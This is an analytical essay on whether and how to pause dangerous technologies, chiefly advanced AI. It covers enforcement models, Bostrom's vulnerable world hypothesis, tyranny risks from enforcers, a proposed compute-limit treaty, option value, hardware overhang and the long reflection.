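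Such a pause would be a stopgap, since Buterin expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. If safety improvements reduced the hazard by only 2% a year, a two-year pause would cut it by about 4%. But Buterin thinks a year of "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacent work. The covid vaccines suggest a speedup closer to tenfold, because developers produced them in under a year when vaccines had usually taken about ten. If emergency work sped up AI safety as much, a two-year pause would cut the hazard by about a third.

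## What would enforcing a halt require, and what risks would it add?

A halt on a technology lasts only until the first capable group breaks it. Even a one-year cut in the world's computing power, which Buterin wants to have as an option, would fail if someone secretly kept enough large data centres running.

Suppose that ten governments and companies could develop a forbidden technology, and that each has a 1% chance a year of doing so, independently of the others. The probability that all ten hold back for a year is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, and the halt has an even chance of failing within

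ln 0.5 / (10 × ln 0.99) ≈ 6.9 years

Its chance of lasting 30 years, the wait that Binder's model recommends for a technology with a 20% risk, is only about 5%.

How long a halt lasts depends most on its least reliable participant. If nine of the ten participants each have a 0.1% chance of defecting per year and the tenth has a 5% chance, the halt has an even chance of lasting 11.5 years. Halving the chance of defection for each of the nine extends this to 12.4 years, while halving it for the tenth extends it to 20.

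A participant might break a halt without being reckless or greedy. Ten laboratories with the same goals will judge a danger differently, and the most optimistic of them may go ahead even if the other nine are right to hold back. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

### Monitoring and penalties

Inspectors can stop a violation before it succeeds, and penalties can discourage people from trying. In the example with ten equally reliable participants, the two measures have these effects:

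| Enforcement | Successful violations per participant | Even chance of failure within | Chance of lasting 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% a year | 7 years | 5% |
| Penalties halve the number of attempts | 0.5% a year | 14 years | 22% |
| Inspectors stop 90% of attempts | 0.1% a year | 69 years | 74% |
| Both | 0.05% a year | 139 years | 86% |

Good monitoring also makes penalties more effective. If d is the chance that inspectors stop an attempt, G the gain from succeeding and L the penalty for being caught, a self-interested participant will try only if

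(1 − d) × G > d × L

If inspectors stop 90% of attempts to break the halt, a penalty worth a ninth of the gain from succeeding is enough to deter an attempt, but if they stop only 10%, the penalty has to be nine times the gain. Even the largest penalty may not deter a government that believes the technology would make it supreme, or that a rival is about to get it first. Penalties also don't deter people who don't care what happens to them, so only inspectors can stop them.

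### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom makes the best-known argument that civilization needs far stronger enforcement in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) and some grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't un-invent a technology, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black ball so far through luck.

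He illustrates this with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A real bomb requires rare materials, but he imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The American government might have closed every physics department, but the physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked out the reason. Explaining the ban would have spread the secret faster. Foreign scientists would have discovered it anyway.

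Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis says that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization moves far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines this condition by three features. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. And people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

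Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. This is far worse than both world wars but well short of extinction, so the hypothesis could be true even if no technology threatened humanity's survival. Bostrom leaves open whether it is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

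He describes four ways in which a technology could be a black ball:

| Source of the danger | Bostrom's example | What could prevent disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Almost anyone can cause mass destruction | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Close policing of individuals in every country |
| Powerful states gain by attacking | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation | An authority that can restrain states |
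| Many people gain from small harms that add up | Global warming several times worse than expected | Enforceable limits on every country |
| A technology has a hidden flaw | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More careful study beforehand |

Bostrom calls a general halt on technology "exceedingly unpromising". It would require people everywhere to stop inventing almost anything, including new ways to organize institutions, and a successful halt would itself be an existential catastrophe by his definition. He does favour giving up particularly dangerous lines of work, such as laser enrichment of uranium, which could make bomb material easier to produce without making nuclear power much cheaper. But holding back dangerous technologies mainly gives people more time to prepare, and it can't protect them indefinitely if defences stay much harder to develop than weapons.

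He also doubts that changing people's motives would help much. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilization might reduce the risk from easily used weapons by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone. If each power of ten in that range is equally likely, halving the number of attackers changes the outcome in only a small part of the range. Moral enhancement would work better if attacks were rare enough that preventing each one mattered, but if hundreds of people would attack, changing the motives of most of them would still leave dozens.

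The remaining options are policing and global governance. To show what policing could involve, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. AI systems would analyze the recordings and alert officers to suspicious activity. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world output. Governments might have only days to respond to a discovery that anyone could misuse, so they would need to build the system beforehand, even if they left most of it switched off. Bostrom acknowledges that this would create a means of "turnkey totalitarianism", and he does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

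He argues that with both powers in place, people could safely continue most technological development. This weakens the case for a lasting general halt, because institutions strong enough to enforce one could instead forbid only the dangerous uses. But a temporary halt on one technology may need only some of these powers, and only for a limited time.

### Could the enforcer become the greater danger?

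The economist Bryan Caplan had already warned against this kind of solution. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), he considered whether a totalitarian government could rule the whole world and last. He pointed out in a preview of the chapter for Econlib (2005) that Soviet killing fell greatly after Stalin died and that Chinese life became relatively normal after Mao. But people and leaders in both countries could compare them with freer and richer neighbours. A world government would have no neighbours, and better surveillance could help it suppress opposition.

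Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand, though he admits in a passage quoted by Econlib (2008) that this involves guesswork. He also argues that turning to world government to prevent global catastrophes could lead to a worse catastrophe.

The legal scholar Ilya Somin adds that under a world government, people could no longer escape bad rule by moving to another country. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* summarizes this argument. On the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Somin guesses that a world government would have far less than a 50% chance of becoming totalitarian within a century or two, but he thinks even a small chance should worry us. Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, answers such warnings by pointing out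 that anarchy has risks too.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022), Maxwell Tabarrok's reply to Bostrom, argues that governments have come closer than anyone else to devastating civilization. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's. A global surveillance state could enforce a halt only while it stayed in power, so it would have reason to crush dissent and to block harmless inventions that might enrich its opponents. Blocking them could turn a selective halt into general stagnation.

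Such a state might develop the technologies it was meant to prevent. It would want superior weapons to put down rebellions, and Bostrom's system of tags depends on powerful AI. Tabarrok also doubts that the state would use its power well. Governments already have the power to end wasteful farm subsidies, for instance, but rarely do, because the farmers who benefit are well organized.

Caplan's historical examples are good evidence that a world state could kill enormous numbers of people. They are weaker evidence that its rule would be permanent, since all the regimes he describes ended or changed. His argument for permanence depends instead on a world state having no rivals.

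Tabarrok would instead speed up progress on many fronts, which makes an antidote more likely to arrive together with the danger. But discovering an antidote isn't enough, because a vaccine has to reach billions of people and a pathogen may need to be released only once. Tabarrok accepts that moderate international oversight of the most dangerous technologies could reduce risk, as it has with nuclear weapons. His objection is strongest against a global surveillance state, which is far more than most halts would need.

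### Comparing the two risks

Caplan's 5% over a thousand years works out to about 0.005% a year. That is about a quarter of the extinction risk from nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens implied by the specialists' forecasts, and about five times the risk implied by the superforecasters'. But Caplan's estimate is for the world as it is, and the risk would presumably be higher under a government built to enforce a halt.

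Suppose such a government has a 10% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny within 150 years, which is compatible with Somin's guess and works out to about 0.07% a year. If we count permanent tyranny as being as bad as extinction, we can add this to the background hazard of 0.1% a year in Binder's model. For a technology whose 20% risk falls by 10% a year, the best wait shortens only from 30 years to 25, and the chance of avoiding both outcomes falls from 96% to 94%. Deploying the technology immediately would give an 80% chance.

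Under a permanent halt, the risk of tyranny accumulates. If the enforcing government has a 0.07% chance of becoming a tyranny each year, the chance that it does so within a thousand years is about 50%, even if it never fails to stop a dangerous technology.

The danger could also come all at once, when a government first gains the new powers. With the original background hazard, a 30-year halt on the same technology is worthwhile only if the one-off risk of permanent tyranny is no more than about 17%. If the technology starts with a 5% risk, the best wait is about 16 years, and the highest acceptable risk of tyranny is about 2.5%. If it starts with a 1% risk, waiting gains almost nothing, so hardly any risk of tyranny is acceptable.

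These limits assume the halt holds and the government gives up its powers afterwards. They also leave out the chance that the technology itself would help someone establish a tyranny, which would strengthen the case for enforcement. But they show why the danger of the technology has to be weighed against the danger of enforcing a halt. Someone should tolerate a good deal of risk from enforcement if they think a technology is very likely to kill everyone, but very little if they put that danger at 1%.

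### A proposed agreement on superintelligence

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares made their case for a ban, wrote the most detailed plan for enforcing a halt on AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The researchers estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

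The proposal limits the number of calculations that developers can use to train a model:

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring required |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The upper limit is strict, at about a quarter of the calculations that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, released in January 2025. People could keep using existing AI systems, but developers could not train new ones on R1's scale.

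Training a frontier AI model requires thousands of specialized chips, which few companies can make, so inspectors can monitor the chips instead of everyone who might write AI software. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. Inspectors would need continuous physical access until engineers developed tamper-resistant ways for the chips to report their use.

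Sixteen chips are few enough to make cheating slow. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, sixteen would reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in about two years. A violator who secretly linked a hundred groups of sixteen could reach the upper threshold in a week, although coordinating training across separate sites is difficult.

Better algorithms are a more serious problem. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a permitted training run ten years from now could match one a thousand times larger today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also prohibit research towards superintelligence or research that makes violations harder to detect, and use interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. This part of the plan is closer to what Joy wanted because it restricts knowledge as well as equipment. It is also harder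 to verify, because developing a new idea leaves much less evidence than running a data centre.

Countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them, and could face sanctions and visa bans. If these measures failed, the countries enforcing the halt would disrupt the dangerous AI project. That threat is credible against a small country, but much less so against the United States or China. Neither could safely attack the other's data centres, because both have nuclear weapons. If one of them cheated, the other would most likely resume development too, which would end the halt.

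The agreement has no fixed end date and is meant to last until developers can build superintelligence safely, possibly for decades. Its executive council, which would begin with only the United States and China, would govern it and could presumably decide when that condition had been met. Participants could change the training limits without ending the agreement.

Scher and colleagues concede that the plan would mean giving up useful AI, exposing some secrets to inspectors and creating some risk of authoritarianism, though they think that risk would be greater without an agreement. This is plausible for chip inspections, which mostly affect large companies, but less clear for the research restrictions, which could expand as algorithms improved and dangerous training needed fewer chips. The plan would then become more like the policing that Bostrom described.

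Scher and colleagues believe their measures would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them now, but acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord also considers verification the main obstacle to an agreement and thinks people dismiss it too quickly. Besides inspections and chips that report their location, he suggests that countries could make matching cuts in computing power.

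### How enforcement could make things worse

In his 2026 paper on superintelligence, Bostrom lists ways a pause could backfire, though he gives no probabilities. Several of these ways result from weak enforcement. Work might continue in secret, or move to countries and developers that care less about safety. Suppose a halt stops the careful developers and leaves the work to one that is twice as likely to cause a catastrophe. If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the halt must delay that developer by about seven years to bring the risk back to its original level. A six-month delay would cut the risk by only about 5%.

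Governments might also exempt their armed forces. Development would move from companies to military programmes, which would focus more on destructive uses and face less public scrutiny. Bostrom thinks the people running these programmes might be less competent at making AI safe, and that concentrating advanced AI in the military could make a coup easier. An exemption would also undermine inspections, because a violator could move forbidden work to a base that inspectors are not allowed to enter.

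An international agreement could avoid this by covering military systems, but participants might still cheat or accuse one another of cheating. False accusations could be frequent even with good inspectors. Suppose that each year inspectors detect 90% of violations but also wrongly report 5% of honest participants. If there are ten participants, each with a 1% chance of cheating each year, inspectors would report a real violation about once every 11 years and a false one about once every two. If one false report in five caused the agreement to collapse, it would fail about as quickly as it would with no monitoring.

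If a second inspection had to confirm a violation before anyone made an accusation, and its errors were independent of the first's, false accusations would fall to about one every 40 years, and inspectors would still detect 81% of violations. A country that distrusted the inspectors could also check for itself, and the 2025 proposal supports separate American and Chinese verification.

Tighter enforcement makes cheating harder but gives the enforcers more power. Bostrom includes a drift towards totalitarianism in the same list. A leading company that pauses voluntarily avoids most of this danger, because nobody has to force it to stop. Its pause lasts only until a competitor catches up, which at present could happen within months.

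If American and Chinese projects were level, neither could pause alone without falling behind. Bostrom suggests that both could then suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest AI data centres were idle. Idleness is much easier to verify than what a running data centre is doing, and checking it would require no surveillance of the public. But idle centres can't serve customers, so companies could accept a suspension of a few weeks far more easily than one lasting decades, as the 2025 agreement might.

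## When does a pause keep options open, and when does it close them?

People often support a pause because they expect to decide again later, when they know more. Economists call the value of being able to decide later "option value," and they first analyzed it for decisions about land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) argued that the prospect of learning more is a reason to delay irreversible development. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

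### Why waiting can be worth more than a forecast suggests

Suppose a government can dam a valley now, or leave it wild and decide again in twenty years. Once the government floods the valley, it can't restore the valley. The dam would bring benefits of 1 over the next twenty years and 5 afterwards. The wild valley brings nothing for now, but later it will be worth 9 if biologists find useful species there and 0 if they don't, with equal probability.

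Waiting is better than building at once. A government that waits can build the dam if the valley proves worthless and keep the valley if it proves to be worth 9, so it gets either 5 or 9, an average of 7. Building now yields 6, which is the dam's later value of 5 plus the early benefit. A planner who relies on averages would still build now, because the valley's expected later value is only 4.5.

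Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument in general terms. If D is the later value of developing the land and W the later value of preserving it, then

option value = E[max(D, W)] − max(E[D], E[W])

where E means the expected value. The first term is what people can expect if they choose after learning the facts, and the second is what they can expect if they commit themselves now on the basis of averages. In the example, the option value is 7 − 5 = 2. It is never negative, because someone who learns the facts can always ignore them and choose as before. It doesn't depend on any dislike of risk either. Fisher shows that it is the same quantity as the value to a company of being able to postpone an investment.

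Waiting has this extra value only if people learn something in the meantime and can act on it. Hanemann (1985) writes in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives as time passes, whether or not anyone develops the land. But people may learn much more about some technologies by using them. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in Economic Policy, describes the economist Joshua Gans's view that some harms from AI, such as whether it will replace workers, are hard to assess without putting it on the market. If he is right, slowing down does little to help people learn about those harms.

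Gans makes an exception for a rollout that nobody could reverse. A society that finds AI is putting people out of work can tax it, restrict it or retrain the workers. But nobody would be left to respond if AI killed everyone, so society has to learn about existential risks without putting the technology into full use.

### How much restraint does the prospect of learning justify?

The dam is an all-or-nothing choice, but people can often use more or less of a technology. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) asked whether people should consume less of a possibly toxic substance now because they expect scientists to learn more about the damage later. In their model, people consume the substance in two periods, with research in between, and the damage depends on the total consumed.

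The prospect of research has two opposite effects on how cautious people should be now, so the answer is not obvious. If people will understand the danger better later, they can expect to handle it better, which is a reason to worry less now. But their later choices will also depend more on what scientists find, which makes the future less certain. Prudent people prepare for that uncertainty by holding back.

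Gollier and colleagues measure the two effects with the utility function v, which gives the value of a level of consumption. Risk aversion is A = −v″/v′ and measures how much people dislike uncertainty. Prudence is P = −v‴/v″ and measures how much they save because of it. Expecting research makes people more cautious today only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. For the utility functions economists most often use, A is γ/c and P is (γ + 1)/c, where c is consumption and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The condition is therefore

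γ + 1 > 2γ

which holds only if γ is below 1.

This makes it awkward to combine with the growth models, in which civilization has a chance of an unlimited future only if γ is above 1. When γ is above 1, expecting better research is a reason for less restraint today, unless another consideration outweighs it.

Gollier and colleagues model irreversibility by assuming that people can't remove the substance faster than it decays. This always gives a further reason for restraint, as Arrow, Fisher and Henry had argued. In a simulation with γ at 0.5, the best level of information cuts early consumption from 10 units to 4 without this assumption and to less than 2 with it. With γ at 2, the effects of information and irreversibility conflict, so better information can either raise or lower early consumption.

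The result covers only the effect of expected research. A substance that is likely to be deadly deserves restraint whether or not anyone is studying it. The model fits a danger that accumulates with use, such as carbon dioxide, better than one that could kill everyone the first time it is used. For the second kind, irreversibility is likely to matter far more than γ.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply similar reasoning to a technology that could spread through the whole economy. It makes output grow faster but may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, some industries that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. In their numerical example, such a disaster has a 20% chance of happening, would come after 20 years on average, and would leave half of the industries using the technology unable to switch back.

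As the years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that there won't be one. If μ is the probability that a disaster is coming and λ is the rate at which it would arrive (5% a year), μ falls at the rate

λμ(1 − μ)

It starts at 20% and falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. The best policy is to adopt the technology first in the industries where a disaster would do the least harm, then extend it to others as confidence grows. Adoption takes about 40 years to reach every industry if the technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. With the paper's figures, no industry should adopt the slower-growing technology for about the first 18 years, partly because it starts out no better than the old one.

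Surprisingly, a better technology should spread more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster growth also means a worse disaster. When the long-run benefits are very large, a few years' delay gives up only a small part of them. Private companies would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage.

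These figures depend on the assumption that people learn at the same speed however few industries use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can recognize many misuses before a technology is widespread, but they accept that people could learn more from early use, which might justify small experiments. The disaster in their model also leaves a working economy behind, so the figures don't apply to a technology that could cause extinction.

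### Two outcomes that nobody can undo

Precaution can have irreversible costs too. The OECD gives the example of equipment that people can't convert to another use, such as a fishing fleet. The economist Charles Kolstad made a similar point about pollution. A company that installs filters and then learns that the pollution was harmless can't get its money back. When he assumed in a model that such spending couldn't be recovered, early precaution was no longer the best policy.

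The loss from giving up a technology is much larger if people can never resume it. They must then weigh two irreversible outcomes, a catastrophe caused by the technology and lasting stagnation without it. Option value favours a pause that lets people later either resume the technology or give it up, but it can count against a pause that is likely to become permanent.

Suppose that a technology has a 20% chance of being fatal. A future in which it works is worth 1, lasting stagnation without it is worth 0.05 and extinction is worth 0. Using the technology now has an expected value of 0.8. A pause would reveal whether it is fatal, but would expose civilization to a 1% risk of extinction from other causes. If people learn that the technology is safe, they use it, and if they learn that it is fatal, they give it up and stagnate. A pause that is certain to end is worth

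0.99 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.05) = 0.8019

which is slightly better than acting now. Let q be the chance that the pause becomes permanent whatever people learn. Its value is then

0.99 × [(1 − q) × 0.81 + q × 0.05]

This is above 0.8 only if q is below about 0.25%, or one in 400.

The limit is so low because the knowledge is worth very little. People who find out that the technology is fatal avoid extinction, but the outcome they get instead is worth only 0.05. This adds 0.01 to the expected value of waiting, and the state risk cancels most of that gain.

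A pause is much more useful if researchers can make the technology safer. If they repair half of the fatal cases, the chance of success rises from 80% to 90%, and the pause is worthwhile as long as its chance of becoming permanent is below about 11%. The value of stagnation matters as well. If a stagnant world is worth 0.5 instead of 0.05, the limit is about 23% even without any repairs. The table gives the highest acceptable chance of permanence for more and less dangerous technologies:

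| Chance that the technology is fatal | Pause only reveals the truth | Pause also repairs half the fatal cases | Pause only reveals the truth, but stagnation is worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Never worthwhile | 5% | 9% |
| 20% | 0.25% | 11% | 23% |
| 50% | 4% | 36% | 98% |

With a 10% danger and stagnation at 0.05, a pause that only reveals the truth isn't worthwhile, even if it is certain to end, because the 1% state risk outweighs the benefit of the knowledge.

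The example also assumes a perfect test. If the test missed half of the fatal cases, the pause would be worth about 0.797 in the 20% case, less than acting now. Wrongly condemning a safe technology loses the same future as a pause that never ends, so the 0.25% limit has to cover the chance of either a false alarm or a permanent pause.

### Does pausing AI make stagnation more likely?

Some longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, argue against pausing AI because they think a worldwide pause makes the second irreversible outcome, never building AI, more likely. They consider that outcome almost as bad as extinction.

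A pause could still be worthwhile even if all of this is true. With stagnation worth 0.05, shifting one percentage point of probability from success to permanent stagnation lowers the expected value by 0.0095, while shifting one point from extinction to success raises it by 0.01. Leaving aside the state risk, a pause that cut the risk of extinction by ten points would therefore be worthwhile unless it raised the chance of permanent stagnation by more than about ten and a half. Pausing has a real drawback, but advocates of the argument would have to show that it outweighs the gain in safety.

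Assuming that stagnation is worse would strengthen the case against a pause. If stagnation is worth only a billionth of a successful future, finding out that AI is fatal is useless, since giving it up is practically as bad as dying from it. In the 20% case, a pause that only revealed whether AI is fatal would then always be worse than acting now. Such a pause makes sense only if stagnation is worth at least 4% of a successful future.

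But if a pause repairs half of the fatal cases, its limit hardly depends on the value of stagnation, falling only from about 11% to about 10%. Even someone who considers stagnation as bad as extinction therefore has good reason to support a pause during which researchers make AI safer, though they should oppose one during which nobody does that work.

The acceptable chance of getting stuck also depends on what "permanent" means. If a stuck pause ends after 500 years, and people face the 0.02% annual extinction risk implied by the specialists' forecasts for nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens during that time, they have about a 90% chance of surviving it. On an impersonal view of a very long future, the lost time is trivial. The highest acceptable chance of getting stuck then rises from 0.25% to about 2.5%. If the pause prevents half of the fatal cases, it is better than acting now even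 if it is certain to last 500 years.

### How a pause could harden

Bostrom lists a pause that turns into a permanent ban among the ways that pausing AI could backfire. Governments could announce a short pause for safety work and then extend it repeatedly, without anyone deciding on a permanent ban.

He suggests that ordinary procrastination could have this effect. A swimmer who has decided to get in may still hesitate at the edge of cold water, because the shock is immediate and the pleasure comes later. Officials who have planned to launch a dangerous technology next year could hesitate for the same reason when the day comes, and put it off for another year. If they do this every time, they will never launch it, even though they always intend to.

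The same thing could happen without any weakness of will. Bostrom argues that old and sick people should want superintelligence sooner than young and healthy people. If the people in charge are always fairly healthy, they may reasonably prefer to wait a few decades. By then, new people will be in charge, and they may prefer to wait for the same reason. He thinks competition would probably prevent an endless delay, but he worries more about a single dominant power or an international body that can choose the date freely.

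Some people would also profit from the delay. Gollier and Treich (2020), in *Precautionary principle*, warn that interested parties can exploit a lack of scientific evidence, and that governments can use precaution as a cover for protectionism. If a treaty prohibited new AI models but allowed existing ones, the company that owned the best existing model would have an incentive to find new dangers in its rivals' proposals. Inspectors might be reluctant to report that their work was no longer needed. But investors would press to end the pause, as would patients waiting for new treatments, so it isn't obvious that vested interests would prolong a pause in AI. Vested interests are more likely to prolong a pause when the benefits of resuming are spread thinly over many people who don't know about them.

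Expertise can disappear during a halt. In the 2000s the United States needed more of a secret material, code-named Fogbank, to refurbish some of its nuclear warheads. The government had made it in the 1980s but kept few records of the process, and nearly all the staff who understood it had retired or left. Engineers took several years to work out the process again.

Researchers may leave a field before a ban affects them. Gans (2024) cites a study by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a court case raised the possibility of wider legal liability. A pause with no clear end could drive people away in the same way, including those doing the safety research that was the reason for the pause.

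Lost expertise seems more likely to slow a restart than to prevent one. The Fogbank engineers eventually succeeded, and AI researchers publish far more than weapons laboratories do. Losing expertise is a bigger problem if the public is also hostile to the technology, because politicians have little reason to spend years rebuilding a field that voters dislike.

Bostrom thinks the origin and scope of a pause affect how likely it is to become permanent. A pause that officials impose for technical reasons is less likely to last too long than one driven by a political movement that makes the idea of superintelligence shameful. He sees the greatest danger of permanence in a strictly enforced worldwide ban, because nobody could continue development. A ban in one country is less likely to become permanent because its citizens can see what happens elsewhere. If other countries use the technology safely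 for ten years, the ban will be hard to defend.

Some past pauses ended within months, while others turned into much longer halts. Nobody has studied a large enough, fairly chosen sample to estimate how often a pause becomes permanent. It would be very hard to show that the chance of a pause becoming permanent is below 0.25%, so in the 20% example, the case for a pause that only gathers information is weak if stagnation is nearly worthless. Showing that the chance is below 11% is more realistic, particularly for a short pause by a few companies.

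### Ending too soon

A pause could also end before anyone has learned or repaired anything. In the 20% example, this loses much less than a permanent pause would. People return to the same 80% chance of success after running the 1% state risk, so the value falls from 0.8 to 0.792. A pause that could repair half of the fatal cases is worthwhile even if there is a 92% chance that it will end too soon, as long as it doesn't also risk becoming permanent.

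A pause may not keep options open if its failure leaves the world worse off. Bostrom warns that people may conclude that an early pause was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. A hardware overhang could also build up during the pause, and better algorithms would add to it. The first models after the pause would then be much more powerful than the last ones before it, and people would have had no experience with systems in between.

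Suppose that chips double in performance per dollar every two years, and that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result every year. After a pause of a given length, developers with the same budget could make this jump at once:

| Length of the pause | Increase in effective computing power |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 times |
| 2 years | 8 times |
| 5 years | 180 times |
| 10 years | 33,000 times |

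Overhang is therefore a weak objection to a pause of a few months, but a serious one to a pause of ten years. If overhang raised the danger after a failed pause from 20% to 30%, the highest acceptable chance of the pause ending too soon would fall from 92% to about 47%.

The table probably overstates the problem for a long pause, because companies would have less reason to buy chips or search for better algorithms if they weren't allowed to train new models. A pause could also prohibit work on algorithms, as the 2025 proposal for an agreement on superintelligence does. If only chips improved, the jump after ten years would be 32-fold.

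Governments could also limit how quickly developers used the surplus. If they allowed effective computing power to increase fourfold each year after the pause, the 33,000-fold surplus would last seven and a half years, and people could study each generation of systems before the next arrived. But the temptation to cheat would be greatest in those years, because a violator could leap far ahead of everyone else.

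In the worst case Bostrom describes, a pause lasts until people can build superintelligence on ordinary consumer hardware. Nobody could then control who built it or how carefully. Stopping progress in chips as well would prevent this, but the wider halt would disrupt more of the economy and disperse more expertise. That can make the pause more likely to become permanent.

### Dates, conditions and research

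The simplest way to end a pause is to set a date. The open letter of March 2023 asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. According to Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI*, more than 1,000 researchers and executives signed it, including the economist Daron Acemoglu, who co-wrote the model of gradual adoption. Six months was a minimum, so the letter set no date by which a pause had to end.

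A firm end date protects well against hardening, because nobody has to agree for the pause to stop. But the technology may still be dangerous on that date. Governments can renew the pause, but then they need a rule for what happens if they can't agree. A pause that lapses unless they renew it is more likely to end too soon, and one that continues until they lift it is more likely to harden. The 2025 American pause on dangerous pathogen research was of the second kind, so it became open-ended.

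How many times a pause can reasonably be renewed depends on how fast the risk of it becoming permanent grows. If a pause that repairs half of the fatal cases has a 1% chance of becoming permanent each year, the cumulative chance reaches the 11% limit after nearly 12 years. With a 5% chance each year, it reaches the limit in a little over two years.

The main alternative is to resume when the technology meets a safety standard. Bostrom thinks this might be better in theory than an outright ban, but that precise enough criteria would be hard to write. The October 2025 statement on superintelligence shows the difficulty, because it doesn't define the scientific consensus it requires.

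How many experts have to agree matters a great deal. Suppose that ten reviewers examine the technology in the 20% example. Each has a 5% chance of rejecting it if it is safe and a 20% chance of approving it if it is fatal, and they make their mistakes independently. They vote once, and a rejection is final. With stagnation worth 0.05 and no repairs, the results are:

| Approvals needed | Chance of rejecting a safe technology | Chance of approving a fatal one | Value of the pause |
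|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 40% | Practically zero | 0.500 |
| At least 8 | 1% | 0.008% | 0.793 |
| At least 6 | 0.006% | 0.6% | 0.802 |
| Any 1 | Practically zero | 89% | 0.793 |

Acting now is worth 0.8, and only the rule that requires six approvals does better. Requiring unanimity protects best against a fatal technology, but it is by far the worst rule overall. It is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, because the most pessimistic reviewer decides for everyone.

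Voting again helps if the reviewers' mistakes are independent each time. Under the unanimity rule, a safe technology would fail ten votes in a row only about once in 9,000 cases, and a fatal one would still almost never pass. But a reviewer who opposes the technology on principle will vote against it every year. Some signatories of the 2025 statement object to superintelligence however safe it is, and if people like them had a veto, a safety condition would amount to a permanent ban. Before the pause begins, while nobody knows which side the evidence will favour, governments could reduce this problem by writing down what evidence would satisfy them.

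Whether a pause ends on a set date or when a condition is met, its value depends on research done in the meantime. A pause that also stops safety work has almost no option value, since people will know little more when it ends. Some dangers are easier to study safely than others. Biologists can study the danger of mirror life without creating any, but AI researchers may need access to powerful systems, which brings back some of the risk that the pause was meant to avoid.

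Acemoglu and Lensman propose a "regulatory sandbox" in which industries where misuse would do little harm may use the technology freely, while others must wait until a set date. This preserves expertise and gives the public some experience of the benefits, so the pause is less likely to become permanent. The sandbox works for a technology whose harm depends on where people use it, such as software that could disrupt either a shop or a power grid, but it doesn't protect against a system that could escape from the industries allowed to use it.

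### The long reflection

In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes a much longer wait. He thinks humanity should first reach what he calls existential security, where the risk of catastrophe is low and stays low. Then, in a period he calls the long reflection, it should work out what kind of future would be best before permanently committing to one. People would go on with their lives and with most kinds of progress while philosophers, scientists and the public debated questions such as how far to change human nature and what to do with the resources of space.

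The long reflection is a pause on irreversible choices, not on technology in general. It comes after the dangerous period, and reaching it may require new technologies, such as better defences against pathogens. So it isn't an argument for stopping now and reflecting at today's level of risk. A thousand years of reflection would be fairly safe if the risk were 0.001% a year, which leaves a 99% chance of survival, but not if it were 0.1%.

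It also has a different purpose from a safety pause. Researchers might finish making a technology safe and still not know what people should use it for. Suppose a hurried choice would lead to a future worth 0.5 on average and a careful one to a future worth 0.9. If there were a 1% risk during the reflection and stagnation were worth 0.05, reflecting would be better as long as the chance of never finishing was below about 46%. That limit is far higher than in the earlier examples, but it depends on reflection improving people's values that much. A long debate could also entrench the views of whoever controlled it.

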